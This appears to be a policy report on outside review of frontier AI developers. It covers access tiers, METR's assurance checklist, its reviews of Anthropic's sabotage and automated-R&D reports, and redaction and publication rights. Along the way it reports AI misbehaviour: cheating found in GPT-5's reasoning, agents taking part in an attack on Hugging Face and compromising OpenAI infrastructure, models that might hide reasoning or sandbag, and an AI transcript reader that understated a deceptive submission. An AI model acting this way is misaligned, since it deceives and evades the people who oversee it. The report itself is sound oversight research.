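- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data, with more than 20 business days.

The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes that period as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as at least AL1, but concede that their reading is open to dispute. They believe companies could already offer AL2. During a long review, however, the developer may change the model so much that the reviewers end up testing a different version from the one it releases.

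Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit can support. The levels apply to the company as well as the model, and each includes the access granted at the level before it.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors can catch | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries, written statements from the company, some key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
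| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial internals, safety cases, samples of logs, past incidents, staff across several teams | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results | Problems in anything they did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals and the authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
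| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A company could pass at AAL-1 while lying, because the auditors largely take its statements at face value. Each higher level replaces some of that trust with direct checks, which raises the cost. Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and evaluators agreed on methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, with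 heavy investment.

### The assurance checklist

Reviewers with lower levels of access have to rely on the developer's word for many facts. METR's assurance checklist asks the developer to state such facts in writing. METR first used one in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities, and its monitoring of the model's reasoning, were not misleading. METR left the specific wording out of its public report on GPT-5, as its employee Lucas Sato explained in an online comment, but it later published the version it sent to Anthropic.

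In that version, METR listed ten assumptions and asked Anthropic to explain each answer briefly. Among other things, it wanted to assume that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability
- the model had no surprising features that METR had not heard about, such as learning during use or a notepad shared between many copies
- the model did not do enough computation between one visible word and the next to reason about complex matters out of sight
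- Anthropic had not trained the chain of thought to please human readers, or penalised it for mentioning deception and similar misbehaviour
- no version of the model had deliberately done badly on tests during training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this
- METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic had seen
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential.

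A written denial is useful because a developer can leave an awkward fact out of a report without making a false statement. Once METR asks about that fact directly, Anthropic has to disclose it, decline to answer or lie. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, which would allow anyone who knew an answer was false to object. Direct questions can also prompt a company to check what it believes, as happened when METR pressed Anthropic for more detail about its chain-of-thought training.

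Several checklist items cover only what the company knows or has observed, so a company that has never looked for a problem can truthfully answer that it knows of none. METR fixed this weakness for deliberate underperformance by also asking about the monitoring, but other items have no such safeguard.

METR then tried to check Anthropic's answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them, so that any discrepancy would show up. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal chat system for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very weak check. Even if one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, METR would miss the problem 80% of the time by interviewing one of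 them at random, and about 33% of the time by interviewing five. These figures also assume random selection, and employees who volunteer in response to the company's call are not a random sample.

METR's two checks also interfere with each other. When more employees read the answers and have the chance to object, fewer are left to interview who haven't seen them. A reviewer could avoid this by holding the interviews before the company circulates its answers.

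METR could not verify some of the other evidence at all. Anthropic gave it estimates of the increase in "effective compute" between models, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic used the estimates to help argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. It explained part of its method, and METR considered the estimates material to its assessment but could not confirm that they were accurate. An auditor would need the company's computing records to check them.

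### Gathering evidence from four companies

METR widened its approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would start a "rogue deployment", meaning they would run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at each company as a whole during a four-week window, whether or not a release was due.

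Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company's research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy.

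METR's *Progress Report* (2026) organises its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. As evidence of means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. For motive, it collected incidents from public documents, private disclosures and its own tests, and considered what the companies' training methods might have encouraged. It gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's inclination to misbehave, or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

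To assess opportunity, METR needed to know whether monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. The companies gave METR information about the models' architecture, and METR concluded from it that none of their most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. METR could hardly have established this just by querying the models. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and METR ran its own tests of how well models performed when they could not write out their reasoning.

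METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This conclusion is stronger than one based on a single set of tests because the evidence was varied, although much of that evidence came from the companies. The method also seems repeatable. OpenAI updated its answers to key parts of the questionnaire for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that ran from August to October.

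### Objections to sharing this much

The most serious worry about giving outsiders access is that someone will steal the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. Some kinds of access reveal more than the developer intends. For example, a skilled reviewer can work out details of a model's architecture from its word probabilities.

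Attackers can steal a reviewer's access to models, as they did from METR. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its security measures, which include allowing logins to most services only from approved devices and limiting which transcripts each researcher can see. The following month, attackers stole one of its API keys, the codes that let software use a model. They used it for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR (2026) believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information, and the key worked only for public models. Attackers could have done far more harm with a key to an unreleased model whose safeguards were switched off.

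Developers can reduce this risk without refusing access. They can keep the model on their own servers and let reviewers study its internals through a controlled connection. They can restrict the most sensitive documents to a few people, as Anthropic did at first with its draft report for METR, or show them only in a room on company premises. Companies negotiating mergers similarly use "clean teams", who may see sensitive information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Some newer software lets developers and reviewers run a test without revealing confidential information to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

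Hurel and colleagues want precautions to match the access given. They rate each of six types of access against each security risk, then propose controls and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them. This would help a company that now refuses access because nobody has worked out how to grant it safely. The ratings are based on the judgement of experts who attended workshops or advised on the project, not on how often leaks occur. Google supported the project, and staff from AI companies took part.

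Reviews also take staff time. Someone has to find the documents, answer questions, set up secure access and arrange interviews, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms so that the parties don't negotiate each review from scratch. Updating the same questionnaire for each new model should also take less work than starting a new one. These measures don't help much the first time, and METR thanked staff at all four companies in its pilot for their "substantial effort".

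More material can also make a review worse. A reviewer with five days will not read thousands of transcripts, and a developer could bury an awkward result among them. Charnock and colleagues accept that extra information loses value when time is short. AI tools can do some of the reading. METR used them to search GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The developer can help more by saying which evidence matters. METR asked Anthropic to state which results would have changed its conclusion if they had come out differently. Reviewers could then start with those results and randomly sample the rest of the material.

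It is much harder to stop developers from shaping what reviewers see, because the company usually knows what evidence exists and the reviewer does not. In METR's four-company pilot, any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose their own samples of logs, compare public documents with private ones, and track computing power to look for undisclosed models. They also propose protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and having auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. That rule would give companies a strong reason to cooperate, but a reviewer that needs a company's goodwill may hesitate to apply it.

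### Minimum evidence for common claims

Few claims require the whole package. The table lists a suggested minimum for six common types of claim. With less than that minimum, a reviewer would have to take the developer's word for something that could change the verdict.

| Type of claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Test design, prompts and tools; a helpful-only version to test; the record of elicitation; human baselines; transcripts of all runs, including discarded ones |
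| The model is unlikely to attempt harm | Raw chains of thought; any training that could have distorted them; incident records, with an account of how the company searched for incidents |
| Monitoring would catch an attempt | The share of activity monitored; detection rates on known or planted incidents; architecture facts, if the monitors rely on the chain of thought |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | Access with the safeguards on and off; known vulnerabilities; enough time to try to defeat them |
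| A new model is no riskier than one already reviewed | A list of changes to its training, tools and uses; the method behind any compute estimate; fresh results on the most important tests |
| The company follows its safety procedures | Decision records; internal dissent; interviews with employees whom the reviewer chooses |

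## How incomplete documentation slows and weakens a review

When a reviewer finds something missing, the simplest response is to ask the developer for it and wait. Sometimes nobody did the work, so the reviewer has to do it, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did when they wrote their own definition of severe harm. Sometimes the developer answers and later corrects the answer, so the reviewer has to redo whatever relied on the first version. A reviewer without time for this can only reach a weaker conclusion.

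These effects have different remedies. Waiting delays the review but takes little labour, and a faster reply fixes it. Reconstruction takes labour, and the result may not match what the developer meant. Rework also takes labour, and it tends to come late, after the reviewer has built an analysis on the wrong fact. A weaker conclusion takes no extra time, so a review can finish on schedule and still be badly weakened by missing material.

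### What three gaps can cost

A hypothetical review would take ten working days if the reviewer had everything at the start. Instead, the reviewer finds three gaps, one after another. Each time, the developer takes four days to answer, and the reviewer then spends two days redoing work that the answer affects. The review therefore takes 10 + 3 × (4 + 2) = 28 days.

Suppose instead that the reviewer first spends one day checking for gaps, then sends all three questions at once. The developer answers them together four days later, and the ten-day review runs without interruption. The total is 1 + 4 + 10 = 15 days. The check adds one day, but asking the questions together saves eight and avoiding rework saves six.

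The saving depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Days without a check | Days with a check |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 10 | 11 |
| One gap, which the check finds | 16 | 15 |
| Three gaps, all of which the check finds | 28 | 15 |
| Three gaps, of which the check finds two | 28 | 21 |
| Three gaps, all found, and the reviewer works on other parts while waiting | 16 | 11 |

The check wastes a day if the material is complete, and if there is only one gap, it saves barely more time than it takes. It saves much less when the reviewer can do other work while waiting. The fourth row is probably the most realistic, because reviewers notice some gaps only after they start to follow the argument.

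### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published dated accounts of three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The table shows how many objections METR listed before and after Anthropic's revisions, using METR's labels. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion.

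| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated R&D section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| Review published | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Days between | 69 | 29 | 63 |
| Significant issues | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 | 5, then 4 |
| Minor issues | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 | 4, then 3 |
| Did METR accept the main conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

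In the first review, a pilot, METR asked for more detail in five areas, and Anthropic answered some of the requests in instalments. For example, Anthropic first sent a little information about its method for calculating effective compute. It later explained more of the calculation and addressed whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark fitted the trend from early in its training.

METR's most useful follow-up question was about training pressure on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Anthropic had first answered on the assurance checklist that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A completeness check would have missed this problem, because Anthropic had supplied an answer.

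The correction was directly relevant to METR's analysis. Anthropic had argued that if Opus 4 had deceptive motives, it would almost certainly have shown signs of them somewhere. METR replied that the model could have learned not to put such motives into words, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. This was one of the three significant issues left in the published review.

The number of issues fell from 23 to 12, but some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original issues. The exact number can't be worked out from these totals. METR says the published report addressed many of the earlier issues, and Anthropic settled others in conversation.

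In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post announcing the exercise, Anthropic's team wrote that it had aimed for a complete and clear assessment at the expense of speed. The review took ten weeks and still left some disagreements with the reviewers unresolved. The team thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of them, but it published anyway because it did not want to delay the work until everyone agreed on difficult questions.

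**Opus 4.6.** The second review was quicker, taking 29 days. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February, and METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. The next day, METR submitted a review of each version so that Anthropic could check them for confidential material, and it published both reviews on 12 March (METR, 2026). Over a quarter of the 29 days therefore came after METR had finished its analysis.

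METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records requests for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. One more sentence in Anthropic's original report would have made at least one of these exchanges unnecessary. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that the behaviour would never appear in testing. The report explained that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability on this test and so had little confidence in the result, but it omitted the result. METR asked, Anthropic confirmed that performance was low, and METR dropped the issue. Anthropic then added information about this to the revised report.

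A more substantial request concerned Anthropic's scan of its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks on which it trains a model by rewarding success) for incentives to seek power. METR initially classed the lack of information about this scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then sent more information about the results and further scans. It also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

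A developer's answer can also make a reviewer trust the rest of a report less. Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

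Anthropic's revision of the Opus 4.6 report removed two significant issues and six minor ones, but the report still omitted a claim that the pilot report had relied on, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. The claim mattered because a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances for sabotage. A simple comparison with the pilot would have exposed the omission, yet METR was still asking for the claim when it reviewed the revised version. METR also remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

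**Automated R&D.** The third review covered only one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but it took nine weeks. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key survey question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates as different as 1% and 45%.

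Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. Five had originally given a more worrying answer, and the company had messaged them for clarification. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) records that METR later learned one of the five had never directly answered that the threshold had not been met. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR had written in March that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, so the mistake had already appeared in a published review.

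METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and accepted the conclusion only because of outside evidence. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information. If the answers had not been reassuring enough, it would have called some issues critical, meaning serious enough to make it disagree with the conclusion.

That outside evidence included the model's record in public use, which METR also relied on partly for its verdict on sabotage. A reviewer working before release has no such record, so the same gap would weaken the verdict more.

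### How much of the delay came from missing documents

These three reviews can't show how much time better documentation would have saved. They have no comparison group of similar reviews with complete material, and the same nonprofit reviewed the same company each time. The dates measure elapsed time, and METR doesn't say how many of those days it spent waiting for answers. The reviews also differed in scope. Reviewing a single section on automated R&D took more than twice as long as reviewing a whole report on sabotage, a difference that is hard to explain by missing documents alone.

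Most of METR's objections were about reasoning. Of the 23 open issues in its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR labelled 20 as problems of "analytical rigor", including all eight significant issues, and only three as problems with the adequacy of the information. In the pilot, only two of the final 12 issues concerned information. Even if Anthropic had sent every relevant document on the first day, METR would still have disagreed with much of what it read.

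However, some of these reasoning problems arose because the work had not been done. METR complained that the Opus 4.6 report lacked direct measurements of how well the model could reason out of sight when researchers made a serious effort to draw out that ability. It also wanted an analysis of how often the model recognised tests and how this changed its behaviour. Filling these gaps would have required new experiments, which may take longer than the review. In the invented example above, the developer takes four days to answer each question, which is plausible for finding a document but optimistic for running an experiment.

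A long exchange can also be a sign that the review is working. If METR had accepted Anthropic's first answer about pressure on the chain of thought, it would have finished sooner and published a worse analysis. A developer can judge its own preparation by what the reviewer had to ask. Requests for a number that already existed suggest poor preparation, but the developer invited the reviewer to challenge its argument.

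### When the deadline does not move

METR had weeks for each of its three reviews of Anthropic's reports. Evaluators who test a model before release usually have less time. If they have five days and wait four for an answer, only one day remains for the work that depends on it. They then have to narrow the work, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's Astra model, or rely on the developer's unverified claims.

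The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the longest continuous access that companies had given any outside evaluator before release. OpenAI gave two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind gave three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI gave more than five weeks. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

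These figures make the industry look better than it is, because they give each company's longest window, and other evaluators of the same model may have had far less time. They also rely heavily on the companies' own survey answers, and xAI did not name its evaluators. Nor do they show whether the testing happened early enough. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5, for example, finished too late to inform the company's decision to deploy the model widely among its own staff.

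Incomplete data prolonged an investigation at OpenAI in August 2026. The company let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee examine how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the team spent six days on the premises in total. The team had planned to spend two, according to its explanation quoted by a commenter on the report. OpenAI invited it back twice to look at more data and run more experiments because the dataset behind earlier drafts had limitations.

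The extra days could not fill every gap. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and withdrawn from research. They could examine what the model had done but not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. Their scope also excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

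The team also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, which one commenter blamed on a lack of time. In one case, an AI reader described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive, and METR called the resulting analysis substantially misleading. METR found no specific evidence that the understatement was intentional. But a model from the GPT-5.6 family had played a minor part in the attack, so the family was a poor choice if the investigators had an alternative. With more time, people could have read more transcripts themselves.

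Slow documentation can also delay the verdict until the company has newer models. Anthropic's pilot report appeared at the end of October 2025 but described that summer's risks, with only limited discussion of newer models. METR's verdict on automated R&D, published in May 2026, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

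A developer can give the reviewer more time by sharing some of the documentation before the model is finished. Test designs, descriptions of monitoring and definitions of harm don't depend on the final model, so the reviewer could check them while training continues. The developer could then send the final test results and a list of changes. Some work may have to be redone if the plans change, but the short window before release would be left for questions that depend on the finished model. Sending a thin report sooner wouldn't solve the problem, because the reviewer would spend the extra time asking for missing details.

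### Checking for completeness first

Some regulators check that an application is complete before they begin a full review. The US Food and Drug Administration screens medical-device applications for missing items before its reviewers assess the substance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts a detailed technical review only after deciding that the application contains enough information for one. An applicant that sends either agency an incomplete file can lose time before anyone has considered the merits of its product.

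AI reviewers would find this difficult to copy. A regulator publishes a list of what it expects and can refuse to proceed if anything on the list is missing. The METR exercise with four companies had no established template, and METR concluded that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor. Without an agreed list, a developer can reasonably object that nobody told it what to send. A voluntary reviewer also has little power to turn a file away, because the developer may then release the model without a review or find a less demanding reviewer.

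A completeness check could therefore begin as an agreement between the developer and the reviewer. Before the review period starts, the developer would send a list of the evidence behind each claim that the report's conclusion depends on, and the reviewer would have a day to identify gaps. The developer could answer "we have not done this" and still pass the check. The reviewer would then know not to wait for the missing work and could treat it as a known limit on the claim. For a second or later report, the reviewer could also compare these claims with those in the previous report, which would have caught the missing condition about other developers using Claude.

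Even a good list leaves out gaps that nobody knows about. Anthropic's February 2026 report did not consider the platforms through which contractors rate and test its models. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retrospectively raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low and concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. A reviewer checking the February report against a list of safeguards would have found the filters described there, but would have needed a list of every route into the models to notice that the contractor platforms were missing.

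The strongest objection to completeness rules is that they encourage volume over insight, since a company could satisfy a checklist by attaching hundreds of pages and still make a bad argument. METR's reviews partly support this objection. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR rated the information sufficient for every claim it assessed on that measure, but had significant problems with the reasoning behind several of them. The survey of 16 employees would also have passed a check that required only some evidence about automated R&D.

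A completeness check can't replace the review, and it would do harm if a developer advertised a pass as a sign of safety. Whoever runs the check can avoid rewarding bulk by asking the developer, as METR asked Anthropic, to identify the piece of evidence behind each key claim that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. A developer that couldn't identify one would learn something about its own argument before the review began. Reviewers should also be able to reject material for being too long to use.

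AI tools may reduce the work these checks take. For its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. It described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. This doesn't count as an independent check, because the report was partly about the risk from Anthropic's own models, but the criticisms were specific enough for people to verify. Anthropic called them fair and thought these two points would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report without doing so.

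## What may be withheld from the public, and who decides

Even when a developer gives a reviewer everything, the public usually receives less. A developer can keep a fact from the reviewer, show it to the reviewer but remove it from the public version, or restrict what the reviewer may publish. Suppose a company's monitoring software covers only 40% of what its AI agents do. If the company keeps that figure from the reviewer, the reviewer may wrongly accept a claim that the monitoring would catch sabotage. If the company only redacts the figure, the reviewer can still take it into account, but the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement. If the company can also stop the reviewer from calling the monitoring inadequate, the public may never learn of the problem.

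### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

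Concern about misuse is understandable because a detailed account of how a filter blocks questions about weapons would also help someone trying to get past it. Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern, since a company can spend a great deal on a training method that a competitor could copy from a short description. Customers who typed private information into a chatbot did not agree to let an evaluator read it. A company that shows outsiders its confidential exchanges with its lawyers may lose the legal privilege that protects them in court.

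These are much better reasons for withholding information from the public than from a reviewer. A vetted reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to build a weapon or a competing model. Trade secrets cause the most trouble, because the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging the risk. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap was a main cause of disputes and redactions.

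In its four-company exercise, METR needed details of the models' architecture to judge whether monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. Reuters reports that the access Anthropic granted METR in October 2026 excludes architecture, customer data and privileged material. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead listed certain architecture details among the things that Anthropic could redact from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR could still use redacted details in its analysis.

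### Four tests for a redaction

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its pilot sabotage report. METR judged them on four criteria, and used the same four for the Opus 4.6 report in 2026:

1. **Scope:** what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the company's public reasons for removing it?
3. **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
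4. **Materiality:** do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, and Anthropic marked each with a footnote. It attributed four to the protection of intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found the intellectual-property label appropriate overall, although one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information that was not intellectual property. METR would have relabelled the public-safety redaction "public safety and operational security reasons". Accurate labels matter because readers who can't see a passage have little else by which to judge whether the company should have removed it.

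On balance, METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

Read literally, the materiality test covers only disagreements between the reviewer and the company. Suppose a redacted passage contains the reviewer's main reason for believing that a model is safe. The reviewer agrees with the company, so the redaction passes the test, even though the reviewer's public verdict depends on the missing passage. METR avoided this problem by also considering how the redactions affected its conclusions as a whole.

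The pilot review shows why that is useful. The only redactions that METR considered material were the effective-compute estimates for Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them, but recommended that the public version summarise them. Anthropic then added to that version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in compute and some details of how the models differed. Readers still did not get the estimate, but they knew it existed and that METR had used it.

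These tests apply only to passages that a company has visibly removed, but a document with no redactions can withhold more than one with five. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit from the Opus 4.6 report information that Anthropic had given METR in private correspondence. Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models.

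A company can also change the wording between versions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had less than doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to two. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

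The difference was relevant to a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Reviewers who check only the marked redactions would miss a change like this, so they also need to compare how confident the company sounds in each version.

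### Who can stop a review from being published

When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in early 2026, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. It did not use the veto. The only change METR reports from this process is that one minor issue was reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had scaled up and changed its training since Opus 4.5. Readers could still learn that METR considered the changes too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong reassurance about Opus 4.6.

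Anthropic had also allowed METR to tell people throughout that it was doing the review. If Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders would have noticed that the review never appeared, but they would not have known whether METR's verdict was damning or the two sides had failed to agree on the wording. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewer may soften a draft to make sure it is published. There is no obvious sign that METR softened its review, since it published a long list of objections. Still, METR wanted Anthropic's future reviews before publication to cover only redactions.

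METR had more control over the public report from its four-company exercise in May. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. However, the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the report did not note these redactions. Omitting such notes is defensible for minor details, but readers could not tell how much supporting evidence was missing.

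In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. METR accepts that companies will redact some information, but it wants to be able to tell readers when a company has done so and whether any findings depend significantly on what is missing.

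The next day, Anthropic announced METR's place inside the company and three tiers of access that it is developing for evaluators. Reuters describes them as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
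| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public without revealing the redacted information. This is a large improvement on the veto. Anthropic still has the final say on each redaction, but an unreasonable one could now embarrass the company.

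SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, has much less freedom because it needs approval to publish. It is reasonable to check such a review for dangerous details, but the power to redact them would be enough. A right of approval also covers the reviewer's verdict. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company during it.

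### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire set different terms for different assessors. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI promises them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of its findings, an arrangement that thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work.

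Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of questions that it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule about unfavourable findings protects the conclusions better than the evidence, because the evidence for almost any serious finding about a company's models will include something confidential.

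thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argued that they do not fulfil the September pledge of employee-level access by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI could reply that this is only the first phase, and thezvi hoped it would lead to something closer to the original promise.

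The shortfall could affect what the assessors find. With an employee's access, assessors can follow a surprising log entry into a system nobody had thought to include in the review. If they are limited to an agreed list of materials, they have to ask the company for more, and in doing so they reveal what they suspect. OpenAI might agree at once, but it would still be deciding which leads they could follow.

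### Why employees need to be free to speak

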